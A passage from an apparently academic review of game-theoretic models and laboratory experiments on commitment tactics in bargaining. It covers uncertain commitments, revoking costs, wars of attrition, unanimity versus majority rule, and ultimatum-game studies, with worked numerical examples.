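Conflict has probability *q*², as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's result, and each side expects (1 − *q*²)/2 of the pie before costs. If Ann waited while Ben tried, she would get half the pie when his attempt failed and nothing when it succeeded, an average of (1 − *q*)/2. She therefore gains *q*(1 − *q*)/2 by trying, which is 1.25 out of 10 in the first column and 0.80 in the second. If Ben waited, she would gain even more by trying. So if an attempt costs less than *q*(1 − *q*)/2, each side tries whatever the other does. Both would be better off if neither could commit,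 because each would then get 5.

Ann may risk a clash even when Ben's commitment is likely to hold. He has demanded the whole pie, so if his commitment holds, she gets nothing even if she has waited. Her attempt only makes a difference if his fails. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, describe this as a bet on being the only one to succeed, which even a small loophole in the other side's commitment can make worthwhile.

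When attempting to commit is costly, players lose a defence against aggressive demands. In the simplified version of Crawford's model, Ben's commitment to 5 could deter Ann from demanding 10, provided it was likely enough to hold. If commitments are costly, Ben has no reason to commit to 5 when he expects Ann to be modest too. But if he stays flexible, Ann has good reason to demand 10. Ellingsen and Miettinen get similar results when attempts are free, as long as players also rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

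### Commitments that never fail

If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain possible instead of one. Pei's restatement of the argument begins in the same way and again leaves each side with only two options, to wait or to demand everything. But if Ben is certain to have bound himself to demanding 10, Ann gets nothing either way, so she waits to save the cost of an attempt. In two of the outcomes, therefore, one side takes the whole pie while the other waits.

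In the third equilibrium, both sides randomise between committing and waiting. Suppose an attempt to commit costs 0.1. If Ben commits with probability *p*, Ann expects 10(1 − *p*) − 0.1 from committing and 5(1 − *p*) from waiting. These are equal when *p* is 0.98. Both sides then commit at once 96 per cent of the time, and each expects only 0.1 out of 10.

None of the three outcomes is a compromise. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded in a forerunner of their paper that the only viable alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship of authority, in which one party gets all the surplus.

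Commitments that always hold thus lead to very different outcomes from commitments that hold 97 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent, two sides that each pay 0.1 for an attempt will both make one, and they lose the pie 94 per cent of the time. This result requires the cost to be small relative to the chance of failure. With a cost of 0.1, answering an attempt with an attempt is worthwhile only if *q* is between about 2 and 98 per cent. Above that range, the peaceful but one-sided outcomes return.

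### Conditions that remove the clash

In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) writes that the main finding of this literature is that costly commitments with uncertain success may make inefficiency unavoidable. The result is sensitive to how the bargaining works.

The outcome depends, for instance, on who makes the offers. In the 2010 model by Miettinen and Perea, the players take turns proposing a division. Before each proposal, both can commit to a minimum share, but the commitments lapse at the end of the round. Larger commitments cost slightly more. The proposer gains nothing from committing, because her best response to any minimum the responder has chosen is either to offer exactly that or to let the round fail. The responder therefore commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait for the next round. They agree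 at once, and the responder has the advantage. If there is only one round and neither side gets anything afterwards, the responder takes the whole pie. If there are many rounds, commitment costs are tiny and each delay reduces the pie's value by 10 per cent, the first proposer gets about 47 per cent of the pie and the responder 53 per cent. Without commitments, these shares would be reversed.

The order of decisions before the talks may matter too. Dutta mentions a 2010 paper by Duozhe Li which shows that inefficiency can depend on whether bargainers choose their demands and decide whether to attempt a commitment at the same time or one after the other.

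Very weak commitments do little damage. With *q* = 0.1, two sides that both demand everything lose the pie only 1 per cent of the time, and each expects 4.95 before costs. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur shows more generally that as both players' power to commit goes to zero, all equilibrium outcomes in his model approach the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a version of Nash's rule that can give more weight to one side's gain.

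Repetition can also help. In Pei's model, two players divide a new pie in every period, and if neither commits, they divide it as they did the last time they agreed. A player who gives in therefore loses more than one pie, because the other side can use the precedent later. This gives both players a reason to bind themselves to half, which they would never do in a single negotiation. If Ann has bound herself to half and Ben demands everything, they lose that period's pie, but the old precedent stands.

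Pei shows that if the players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half the pie in almost every period. They can't do so in every period, because if Ann were certain that Ben would ask for half, she would save the cost of committing, and he could then exploit her flexibility by demanding everything. So both must occasionally stay flexible and occasionally demand the whole pie. If the precedent changed for reasons unrelated to what the players did, they would return to demanding everything or nothing.

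### Holding out until someone gives way

In the models with a single round of demands, a clash destroys the whole pie. Often, though, the parties can keep talking, and they lose time instead. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) studied two negotiators who commit to offers, where each commitment lasts until it decays at random. A negotiator whose commitment has decayed can make a new one. The model has a single equilibrium outcome, a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. Both negotiators begin by committing to incompatible offers, and they reach agreement once one of the commitments decays.

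If each commitment lasts ten months on average and is equally likely to decay at any moment, the first of the two decays after five months on average. If a deal loses about 1 per cent of its value each month, the delay wastes about 5 per cent of the pie, far less than the 64 per cent lost on average in the one-shot game with *q* = 0.8.

Ellingsen and Miettinen also found that the terms of the deal become more equal if commitments decay more quickly. A negotiator whose commitment has just decayed could bind himself again, so the other side has to offer enough that he would rather accept. On average, negotiators get more if they are more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk.

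A bargainer may also hold out without binding herself, because the other side thinks she might be unable to give in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that each player has a small chance of being truly stubborn, meaning that she always demands a fixed share and accepts nothing less. Rational players can pretend to be stubborn. A player who reveals that she is pretending concedes almost immediately, so each side either keeps up the pretence or gives in.

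Suppose Ann and Ben both demand 7 out of 10, and each week's delay reduces the value of a deal to each of them by 1 per cent. Ben could concede now and get 3. If he waits a week, he loses about 0.03, but if Ann gives in during that week, he gets 7 and gains 4. He is indifferent between conceding and waiting if the probability that she gives in that week is 0.75 per cent. In equilibrium, each of them gives in at that rate.

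The longer Ann holds out, the more likely it seems that she is truly stubborn. If that chance starts at 1 per cent, it rises to 100 per cent after 614 weeks. Every rational player has conceded by then, so if both are still holding out, both are truly stubborn and they never agree. Usually somebody concedes much sooner, after about 67 weeks on average. A rational player is indifferent between conceding at once and waiting, so each expects only 3 of the 10. Together they lose the other 4 through delay, even though each is 99 per cent likely to be only pretending to be stubborn.

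Ann can do better by imitating someone less greedy. If she demands 6 while Ben still demands 7, he loses less by conceding to her, and she has to concede at a higher rate to keep him willing to wait. She would therefore convince him that she is stubborn before he could convince her. Abreu and Gul show that in equilibrium the two reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, so Ben has to make up the difference by conceding immediately with some probability. By their formulas, that probability is 68 per cent if each side has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, and 90 per cent if the chance is one in ten thousand. In the first case, Ann now expects about 5 instead of 3.

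This competition to seem slightly more reasonable limits the waste. Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as the chance that a player is stubborn goes to zero. If players can also imitate a wide range of stubborn types, their shares depend only on their patience, and two equally patient players get 5 each. Serious delay therefore requires a real chance that someone is stubborn, or a limited choice of demands to imitate.

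### When everyone has to agree

Miettinen and Vanberg extended the idea of uncertain commitments to groups of three or more. In each round, every member can try to commit to rejecting any deal that gives her less than some minimum. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, and a successful commitment lasts at most one round. A member loses nothing by trying. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division and the group votes. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and everyone has lost some time.

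If every member must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which each member attempts the largest commitment that still allows a deal if everyone else's attempt fails. Suppose three members are dividing 10, each attempt succeeds half the time, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10 per cent. In this equilibrium, a member who isn't committed will accept about 2.7, which is what she can expect from waiting for the next round, and each member tries to commit to about 4.5. They can agree only if at most one attempt succeeds, because 4.5 and two shares of 2.7 already come to about 10.

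A committed member could make a deal possible by asking for less, but she wouldn't benefit from doing so. Suppose Ann and Ben are both committed and Ben insists on 4.5. The third member needs 2.7, which leaves 2.7 for Ann, the same amount she could get by waiting. If she lowered her demand to 2.7, she would gain nothing when Ben was committed and lose a lot when he wasn't.

The waste grows quickly with group size. The next table shows the most aggressive equilibrium for larger groups under the same assumptions.

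| Members | Chance of a deal in each round | Share of the pie lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 19% | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |

A group that decides by unanimity can sometimes avoid this. Miettinen and Vanberg found that if commitments are likely enough to hold, there is also an efficient equilibrium in which the members' demands are compatible. If commitments often fail, at least one member is tempted to demand more to capture what the others give up. Larger groups need more reliable commitments. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that unanimity is especially harmful when the gap between sessions is long.

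Their examples include the European Union, which requires unanimity for some decisions, and the World Trade Organization, which missed a December 2002 deadline because one member blocked consensus. They also mention the Turkish president's public statements about Finland's and Sweden's attempts to join NATO. Observers interpreted those statements as a way to extract concessions from other members.

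Majority rule removes the waste in the model. Suppose two votes out of three are enough. The proposer then needs only one other vote and will choose the member who demands less. If Ben and the third member have both committed to 4.5, either could secure a place in the deal by demanding slightly less. Each has a reason to undercut the other until nobody commits to more than she could get by waiting. The group then agrees in the first round, and before the proposer is known, each member expects a third of the pie.

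Every equilibrium is efficient under any voting rule that requires less than unanimity, not just a bare majority, so a group of ten that needs nine votes would lose nothing to delay.

But under majority rule, a group can approve a deal that leaves a member worse off, and unanimity protects each member against that. Miettinen and Vanberg leave such harms out of their model and assume that an immediate deal is best for the group. In other models, the amount to be divided may grow if the group waits, so a majority may settle too early and unanimity can be the more efficient rule.

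Two bargainers can't use this remedy. Neither Ann nor Ben can be left out of a deal between them, so neither has to worry that someone else will ask for less.

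## The case that commitment mainly moves shares

In Crawford's model and in Ellingsen and Miettinen's, bargainers clash because they make their demands without knowing whether those demands will hold. If Ann and Ben instead both know from the start what each would lose by backing down, they can work out who would give way after a clash, and that person has no reason to provoke one. On this view, they still reach a deal, and commitment only changes how they divide the pie.

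### When both sides know what a retreat would cost

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) has two players simultaneously announce the shares they want. Either can later accept less by paying a revoking cost, which rises with the size of the concession. Both players know these costs in advance. If the demands add up to more than the pie, Muthoo assumes that the players settle on the Nash bargaining solution, with each player's revoking cost subtracted from her gain. Under certain assumptions about the costs, the game has only one equilibrium, in which the demands fit within the pie and nobody pays a revoking cost. A player gets a larger share if her revoking cost rises faster with the size of her concession.

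Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10, and the penalty for backing down is 2 per unit conceded for Ann but only 1 for Ben. (These numbers illustrate Muthoo's set-up and are not from his paper.) If Ben demands 5 and Ann demands 5.5, one of them has to concede half a unit. If Ann concedes, she gets 5 and loses 1 to the penalty, so she ends up with 4 and Ben with 5, and the product of their gains is 20. If Ben concedes, he gets 4.5 and loses 0.5, so he ends up with 4 and Ann with 5.5, and the product is 22. Nash's rule selects the larger product, so Ben concedes and ends up with 4. If he had demanded 4.5 at the start, he would have avoided the penalty and kept all 4.5.

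Ann can keep pushing in this way until she has 6 and Ben has 4. If she then asks for 7.5, the rule makes them both concede. She gets 6.5 but loses 2 for conceding one unit, which leaves her with 4.5 instead of 6. When the cost of each unit conceded is constant, the ratio of Ann's share to Ben's is 1 plus her cost per unit to 1 plus his, which here is 3 to 2. If conceding cost her 5 per unit, she would get 7.5.

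In Muthoo's model, then, weakness can be strength, as Schelling argued, and no surplus is lost. But Muthoo rules out an impasse by assuming that the players settle after a clash. How they settle also matters. Dutta reports that Leventoglu and Tarar replaced Nash's rule with alternating offers and found that the outcome is fully efficient only in the limit where the players don't mind waiting.

### How a harsh demand strengthens the other side

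In his thesis, Dutta allowed for an impasse. If the players' demands clash, each player either sticks to her demand or accepts what the other has left her and incurs the revoking cost. If both stick to their demands, neither gets anything.

Suppose the revoking costs are still 2 per unit for Ann and 1 for Ben, and Ann demands 9, expecting Ben to ask for 1. He asks for 3 instead, so the demands exceed the pie by 2. If Ben backed down, he would get 1 but lose 2 in revoking costs, so he would rather have no deal. If Ann backs down, she gets 7 and loses 4, which leaves her with 3. Since that is better than nothing, she backs down and Ben gets 3.

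Ann's greed committed Ben to standing firm. She had left him so little to fall back on that he risked almost nothing by refusing to yield, and she could see that he would refuse.

If Ann demands 7 instead, Ben would get 3 by backing down, so he would have to ask for more than 6 before he preferred an impasse. But Ann would rather have no deal than concede more than about 5.3, so he can't force her to retreat.

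The same test rules out demands by Ben that leave Ann too little. In equilibrium, she can get any amount between 5 and 7.5. The next table compares this range with Muthoo's prediction as backing down becomes more expensive for both.

| Ann's cost per unit conceded | Ben's cost per unit conceded | Ann's share in Muthoo's model | Ann's share in Dutta's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 to 7.50 |
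| 20 | 10 | 6.56 | 6.45 to 6.77 |
| 200 | 100 | 6.66 | 6.64 to 6.68 |

Both models approach a split of two to one, the ratio of the revoking costs.

### Many rounds and the Kalai solution

A single-round model is unrealistic because negotiators usually meet again after an impasse. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) therefore lets players make new demands after each failed round, though this delays agreement. A player incurs a penalty for backing down during a round, but not for making a lower demand in the next one.

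Dutta supports this with the example of talks between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988 over the waters of the Arctic archipelago. At an early round, Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters, which left its negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round they avoided the question of sovereignty, which was in effect a retreat, but they did not face the same constraint at home.

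Dutta first considers bargainers who know each other well. He assumes renegotiation-proofness, which means that they never follow a course of play if both would prefer another that they would follow at some other point in the game. The players then agree in the first round, and their shares depend on patience as well as revoking costs. If Ann's revoking cost is twice Ben's, both costs are very high and the players are equally patient, she gets two thirds of the pie. If instead each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 2 per cent for her and only 1 per cent for him, her impatience cancels her advantage and each gets half.

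As revoking costs become very high, the outcome approaches Ehud Kalai's 1977 bargaining solution, also called the proportional solution. This is the best available deal in which the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs stand in a fixed ratio, such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1. Kalai's theory doesn't specify the ratio, but in Dutta's model the players' patience and relative revoking costs determine it.

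An example that Dutta borrows from Kalai shows how the rule differs from Nash's. Two people divide 100 chips, and the ratio is 1 to 1. If each can cash a chip for $1, both rules give them 50 chips each. If the first person can instead cash each chip for $3, Nash's rule still gives them 50 chips each, worth $150 and $50. Kalai's rule gives the first person 25 chips and the second 75, so that each receives $75.

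The similarly named Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead sets the two gains in proportion to the most each side could get. In the second case those amounts are $300 and $100, so it would again give each person 50 chips.

In Dutta's model, a bargainer who values chips more can end up with fewer of them. Her revoking cost depends on how many chips she concedes, and it is the same whether a chip is worth $1 or $3 to her. But she loses three times as much from an impasse when a chip is worth $3, so she is more willing to retreat. This fits a politician whose voters would punish a climbdown equally severely whether or not she badly wanted the deal. If the revoking cost tripled along with the value of a chip, she would keep her 50 chips.

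### Delay between strangers

Bargainers who don't know each other may fail to coordinate on an immediate deal. To model them, Dutta drops renegotiation-proofness and assumes that their behaviour depends only on the round and the current demands. These players may open with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds. Dutta suggests that they may be following a custom that wastes time in this setting, though it works well in others.

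The delay can't last forever. If a deal is far off, each side would accept a fairly poor offer today, even with its revoking cost. The other side can then gain by lowering its demand just enough to make accepting worthwhile.

Still, the delay can be long. Suppose backing down costs Ann 2 and Ben 1 per unit, as before, and each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10 per cent. By Dutta's formula, strangers may fail to agree for up to four rounds, which wastes 34 per cent of the pie. If the revoking costs are 20 and 10, they may fail for up to nineteen rounds and waste 86 per cent. High revoking costs therefore determine the split almost exactly, but they also make room for much more waste. (If the players are equally patient, the possibility of delay doesn't widen the range of splits they might agree on.)

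Dutta's result also requires that players can back down, even if the penalty for doing so is very high. If they can't back down at all within a round, any division is possible, even between patient, well-informed players. Endless disagreement, in which both always demand everything, is also possible. Ann without her steering wheel can't back down either, so Ben can't induce her to give way by demanding less.

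### Commitments that expire after each round

In Miettinen and Perea's alternating-offers model, bargainers also agree immediately, even though nobody can break a commitment while it lasts. Commitments expire after each round, as when a government gives its delegates new instructions after failed talks.

Suppose Ann makes the only offer on how to split a pie worth 10. If it fails, a third party will later split the pie equally, when each half will be worth 4.5. Without commitments, Ann offers Ben 4.5 and keeps 5.5. If both can first commit to a minimum share, Ben commits to 5.5 and Ann gets 4.5, so Ben gains the whole advantage Ann had from making the offer.

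Ann stays uncommitted because a commitment would have a small cost and gain her nothing. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a small cost of this kind made a clash unavoidable, because it gave players a reason to abandon modest commitments. Here it prevents a clash, because everyone knows who will make the offer and commitments last only one round. Miettinen and Perea say that waste would return if players expected their commitments to bind in later rounds.

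### When a concession sets a precedent

When people bargain repeatedly, their commitments can depend on whether they will remember a concession. In Pei's repeated game, each division becomes the default for the next. Patient players can then commit to half each in almost every period, though in a single round they would commit only to demanding the whole pie.

A precedent can be worth far more than the pie that created it. If each period's pie is worth 1 per cent less to Ann than the one before, half of all later pies together is worth 99 times as much to her as half of today's. In Pei's equilibria, a player whose precedent gives her nearly everything can expect to go on getting nearly everything. Her opponent therefore stands to lose far more by giving in once to an excessive demand than by standing firm, which forfeits only the current pie.

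The same sums also make demanding everything more tempting, but Ann's demand fails whenever Ben has committed to half, as he probably has.

Pei's equilibria don't rely on wasteful punishments either. After any history of play, the players could gain almost nothing by renegotiating. This makes cooperation more plausible than it would be if each side had to threaten years of conflict over any unfair demand. But Pei proves only that such equilibria exist. The same game has other equilibria in which both sides demand the whole pie almost every time once one side's precedent gives it everything, so even patient players who bargain repeatedly may do badly.

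### Ruling out some actions and keeping others

A commitment can rule out some actions and leave others open. A candidate may promise not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage, and a general who burns a bridge can still choose how to fight. Bade, Haeringer and Renou studied unconditional commitments of this kind in *Bilateral Commitment* (2006). In their model, two players simultaneously rule out whichever of their own actions they choose, and then each picks from those that remain.

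Bade and colleagues proved that players who can reach an outcome in this way can also reach it with a simple pair of commitments. One player commits to a single action, and the other commits only to an upper or lower limit on his own action, set at his best response to hers. In every such outcome, therefore, one player is best-responding to the other.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price equal to 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Without commitments, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm commits to producing 6, the other does best by producing 3, and they earn 18 and 9 respectively. Commitments can lead to either outcome, or one in between, so they can shift profit towards one firm and reduce the total from 32 to as little as 27.

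The firms would earn 18 each if both produced 3, but these commitments can't achieve that outcome, because a firm's best response to 3 is 4.5. Bade and colleagues show that, except in special cases, players can't reach an efficient outcome with such commitments, even if they can commit in several steps.

Commitments can still benefit both sides when both would do better with a leader and a follower than they do when they act simultaneously. In a basic model of tax competition, Bade and colleagues found that two countries could use limits on their own tax rates to moderate a race to the bottom. Their results apply to games in which players choose from a continuous range and small changes have small effects on payoffs. This leaves out Chicken and the Nash demand game, where asking for slightly too much can cost a player everything. (Bade and colleagues refer to separate work by Renou that characterises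 equilibrium payoffs in commitment games more generally.)

### Whether a commitment holds by chance or by choice

Optimists and pessimists disagree largely because they make different assumptions about why a bargainer sticks to her demand. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever share the bargainer asks for. In Dutta's models, a bargainer compares backing down with an impasse and chooses whichever would hurt her less.

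In an early draft of his paper on uncertain revoking costs, Dutta objected to treating a commitment's success as a matter of chance. He could easily think of events that would force someone to stick to a demand, such as an unexpectedly high cost of retreat, but found it harder to see what would force someone to back down with a fixed probability, whatever the other side did. Suppose Ann and Ben both demand the whole pie and both commitments fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that the two then become flexible and share it. But if failure only means that the cost of retreat turned out to be low, each still wants the other to retreat.

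Some commitments fail by accident. In Miettinen and Vanberg's example of climate talks, new evidence undermines a country's position, and a fixed probability of failure describes that case reasonably well. It fits less well when a leader decides whether to accept a humiliating deal, because her decision surely depends on how humiliating the deal is.

It also matters whether bargainers know their revoking costs when they make their demands. Muthoo assumes they do, but politicians often have to guess how the public will react. Dutta mentions the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could be sure which way public opinion would swing when it made its demands. Hazare then attracted unprecedented support, so he would have lost much credibility by retreating, while the government had less to lose. Rallies and opinion polls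 made this plain to everyone, and the government backed down.

Dutta's model of such disputes keeps the uncertainty but lets players choose whether to back down. They make this choice after stating their demands and then learning both sides' revoking costs.

The pessimistic result still holds if each commitment turns out to bind either completely or not at all, as in the simplified version of Crawford's model. However likely commitments are to bind, there is an equilibrium in which both sides demand everything, and if that probability is below one half, every equilibrium is wasteful. A player whose commitment binds never backs down, and one whose commitment doesn't bind loses nothing by accepting any offer, so asking for less need not make the other side more likely to give way.

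The result changes if the cost of backing down can take any value in between. Suppose first that Ann and Ben will face the same cost, and that each will observe it with a slight error. Ann demands 7 and Ben demands 6, so before the cost, backing down would leave Ann with 4 and Ben with 3. If the cost turns out to be 3.5, only Ann would have anything left after backing down, so she does. If it is below 3, either of them could back down and still have something left.

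The errors determine who gives way. If Ann sees a cost just below 3, Ben may have seen one just above 3 and will then stand firm, so she gives way. Ben can predict this, so he stands firm at slightly lower costs too, and the argument repeats at each lower cost. The player with the higher demand therefore gives way whenever that is better for her than disagreement. This makes each player want to demand a little less than the other, and Dutta shows that no equilibrium with definite (not randomised) demands leads to disagreement. This holds even if intermediate costs are very unlikely, provided they are possible and the errors are small enough.

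This argument depends on the errors. In another of Dutta's examples, both players see the shared cost exactly, and it is below a quarter of the pie nine times in ten. Both can then demand 7.5 in equilibrium, with Ben backing down at low costs and Ann at moderate ones. At high costs neither backs down, so they lose the pie one time in ten.

When the two sides' costs are independent, agreement depends on how high the costs tend to be. Dutta found no disagreement if high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution, where every value in the range is equally likely. The drawbacks of raising a demand are then that the other side becomes less willing to retreat and that the risk of neither side retreating increases.

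If revoking costs are usually low, disagreement can return. Dutta gives an example in which each side's revoking cost averages about 12 per cent of the pie and very rarely exceeds 40 per cent. Both sides then demand 5.985 out of 10, but both refuse to back down only about once in 100,000 negotiations. Most of the loss comes from the revoking cost that one side incurs when it retreats, which averages about 0.76 out of 10. Deriving the success of commitments from the players' choices therefore almost eliminates impasse in this example, although waste remains.

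If bargainers choose whether to keep their commitments, those who demand 9 should retreat more often than those who demand 7, because a larger demand leaves the opponent with less to lose by standing firm. If chance determines whether commitments hold, a larger demand should not make retreat more likely.

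## What people do when they can commit

Most of the theories so far assume that bargainers care only about their own share and reason correctly about each other. Economists have tested some of these theories by paying people to bargain in laboratories, where the experimenter decides who can commit and who can see the commitments. Participants do commit, and often profit from it, but they rarely demand nearly everything.

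### Responders who ask for half

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play an ultimatum game over 12 euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. A third of the students played the ordinary game. In another third, the responder could first bind herself to refuse any offer below an amount she chose, which the proposer saw before making his offer. In the final third, both players could simultaneously bind themselves to a minimum share. Commitments were free, and nobody could withdraw one.

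If players care only about money, the responder should get next to nothing in the ordinary game. If only she can commit, she should insist on 10 euros, which leaves the proposer with 2, the same amount he would get from an impasse. Chlaß and Miettinen assume that he then agrees. When both can commit, many pairs of commitments that add up to 12 are equilibria, as in the Nash demand game. But the proposer gains nothing by committing, as in Miettinen and Perea's model. If the responder expects him to wait, she should again insist on 10.

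No responder did. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that the average commitment was about 6.4 euros and that the most common was 6, half the total. The true average was probably closer to 6, because their method treats a commitment to 6 as anywhere between 6 and 6.99. When only responders could commit, about 80 per cent of their commitments in the later rounds were to 5 or 6. When both sides could commit, nearly everyone in both roles ended up at 5 or 6.

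The power to commit also made deals more likely. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both players could. The gap widened as people gained experience, because the agreement rate rose in both commitment treatments but not in the ordinary game. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that almost no money was lost to failed deals in late rounds when people could commit.

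Responders therefore earned more. In the last round, they made about 2.3 euros more with commitment than without it, while proposers earned about the same in all three treatments. If commitment only moved shares, the proposers would have lost what the responders gained. Instead, the responders' gain came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed. (Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders out-earned proposers when only responders could commit, but their own test found no significant difference.)

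These results are encouraging for anyone worried about mutual commitment, but they don't refute Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction that both sides will demand everything. That prediction assumes that commitments sometimes fail, and in Jena they never did.

Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders used their power less aggressively than proposers used theirs in the ordinary game, but this depends on how one measures aggression. Those proposers offered about 40 per cent of the total on average, so they tried to keep about 7.2 euros, 5.2 more than they would get from an impasse. A responder who insists on 6 euros is asking for 6 more than she would get from an impasse. Responders were therefore slightly more demanding when measured by gains over the disagreement payoffs, which is how the theory compares the two roles.

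### Why they stop there

Responders' commitments clustered much more tightly around half than proposers' offers did. Because the two roles had nearly mirror-image incentives, Chlaß and Miettinen argue that an aversion to unequal outcomes can't explain the difference.

People may also make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose less money by doing so. Economists formalize this idea as quantal response equilibrium. A proposer who can keep only 3 euros loses just 1 by refusing, so he may well refuse, and a sensible responder asks for less than 9. This explanation fits the results of the treatment in which only responders could commit. When both could commit, proposers still did better by waiting, so the theory predicts that they would commit to less than responders did. But by the last round, the commitments of the two groups were indistinguishable.

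Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity explains more. In their model, a player feels kindly towards someone whose move lets him get more than half, and spiteful towards someone whose move limits him to less than half. Suppose a spiteful player feels each euro the other gets as a loss of two thirds of a euro. If the responder insists on 7, the proposer can get 5, but her 7 euros feel like a loss of 4.67, so the deal is worth only 0.33 to him. He refuses, because an impasse is worth 2. The responder therefore does best to insist on 6, which provokes no spite.

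With the same degree of spite, a responder in the ordinary game would accept as little as 4. Refusing would hurt the proposer less than it would hurt someone with no disagreement payoff, because the proposer would still get 2 euros. In the model, those 2 euros explain much of the difference between the treatments. The difference might therefore shrink if neither side had a disagreement payoff, but Chlaß and Miettinen did not vary those payoffs.

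The reciprocity model has other gaps. With this degree of spite, no responder should insist on more than 6, yet about a fifth of commitments remained above 6 when only responders could commit, and some proposers learned to concede to them. The model is also consistent with proposers committing to 6 but doesn't explain why they would, since they would get 6 by waiting.

The last explanation is that people care about equality of opportunity, measured by how many meaningfully different outcomes each side can choose between. In the ordinary game, the proposer can choose from many divisions, but the responder can only accept or refuse. If both have committed to 6, each has just two options that lead to different payoffs, so neither can complain that the other has more power.

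Chlaß and Miettinen looked for this motive with a test of moral reasoning. Responders who tended to reason in terms of equal rights held out for higher offers in the ordinary game, as the explanation predicts. But proposers who reasoned this way initially demanded more for themselves, although the explanation predicts that they would offer more to make up for the responder's weaker position. This effect faded with experience and had disappeared by the last round.

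An even split may also be the easiest outcome to coordinate on. Splitting 12 into 6 and 6 was obvious to everyone, and hardly anyone seems to have based their choice on the fact that 7 and 5 would give both sides the same gain over an impasse. Countries bargaining over a border or a treaty may have no such obvious midpoint, or may each favour a different one. The stakes were also small, since a proposer who refused to accept 4 euros gave up only 2. A company that stood to lose a large contract might accept terms it considered unfair.

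### Learning not to look

Poulsen tested whether people learn to refuse to see the other side's demand. His 254 participants in Copenhagen played 15 rounds of a Nash demand game with randomly chosen partners. In each round, each pair divided 100 points, worth about $3.60, and one player made the first demand.

In one treatment, the second player always saw the first player's demand. In another, he could choose beforehand not to see it, and the first player knew his choice. The share of second players who chose to look fell from more than 60 per cent at first to less than 15 per cent by the end. Poulsen suggests that they had to unlearn an everyday belief that information is always useful.

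The table gives averages across all rounds, in points. Its last row comes from a treatment in which the first player didn't know what the second had decided.

| Second player's situation | First player asks for | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always sees the demand | 60 | 49 | 35 |
| He refuses to look, and the first player knows | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| He chooses to look, and the first player knows | 63 | 46 | 31 |
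| He refuses to look, and the first player does not know | 60 | 24 | 21 |

Second players gained about 11 points by refusing to look at the first player's demand, if the first player knew about the refusal, while first players lost only about 3. As in Jena, most of the gain came from agreements that would otherwise have failed. When second players saw the demand, they often punished greedy first players by asking for more than was left.

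When second players secretly refused to look at the first player's demand, both players did badly. First players still asked for about 60 and second players asked for about half, so their demands were usually incompatible. When the first player couldn't see their decision, 82 per cent of second players avoided this mistake by looking.

Second players who openly chose to look did even worse than those who had no choice about looking, because first players made tougher demands of them. Poulsen suggests that first players took the decision to look as a sign that the other player would give in.

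First players showed no resentment when the second player refused to look. They asked for more than half in only 5 of 382 such cases. Poulsen points out that this commitment is less aggressive than a pledge to refuse low offers, since it only cancels the other side's advantage.

People often don't give in to a commitment that claims most of the money. Poulsen describes an earlier experiment with Tan in which responders committed to the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers could choose whether to see that minimum. Many proposers declined to look and offered half. Many of those who looked refused to hand over most of the money, even when they knew the responder would accept nothing less.

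He also describes an experiment by Morgan and Vardy in which followers could pay to see a leader's choice. Followers paid less often as the price rose. Leaders kept their advantage when the price was low, although in theory even a small price can destroy it.

### Loose commitments and hired delegates

Participants in Jena could make only unbreakable commitments. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose how binding their commitments were. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder announced the smallest offer she would accept and set the penalty she would pay for accepting less.

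Fewer than 40 per cent of responders set a penalty high enough to make the commitment fully credible. The others earned less than they could have, because proposers were more likely to give in when the penalty was high. Women and people who disliked unequal outcomes were especially likely to commit only partly.

Chen and colleagues tested whether these responders wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer was firm too. They told some responders the smallest share that their proposer would accept. As Chlaß and Miettinen describe the study, this did not change the responders' commitments, which suggests that they had a different reason. The result also counts against Schelling's advice that someone who learns of a prior commitment should stay uncommitted. In Jena, by contrast, responders committed to slightly less when the proposer could commit too, even though they had to choose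 without seeing what the proposer had done.

Schelling's bargainers often commit by sending someone else to bargain for them. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, let players in an ultimatum game do the same. In Poulsen's account of the design, a responder wrote a contract stating how much her delegate would earn for each result, and nobody could renegotiate it. The delegate earned nothing if he made no deal. She could make him turn down all but the largest possible offer by paying him only for accepting that one.

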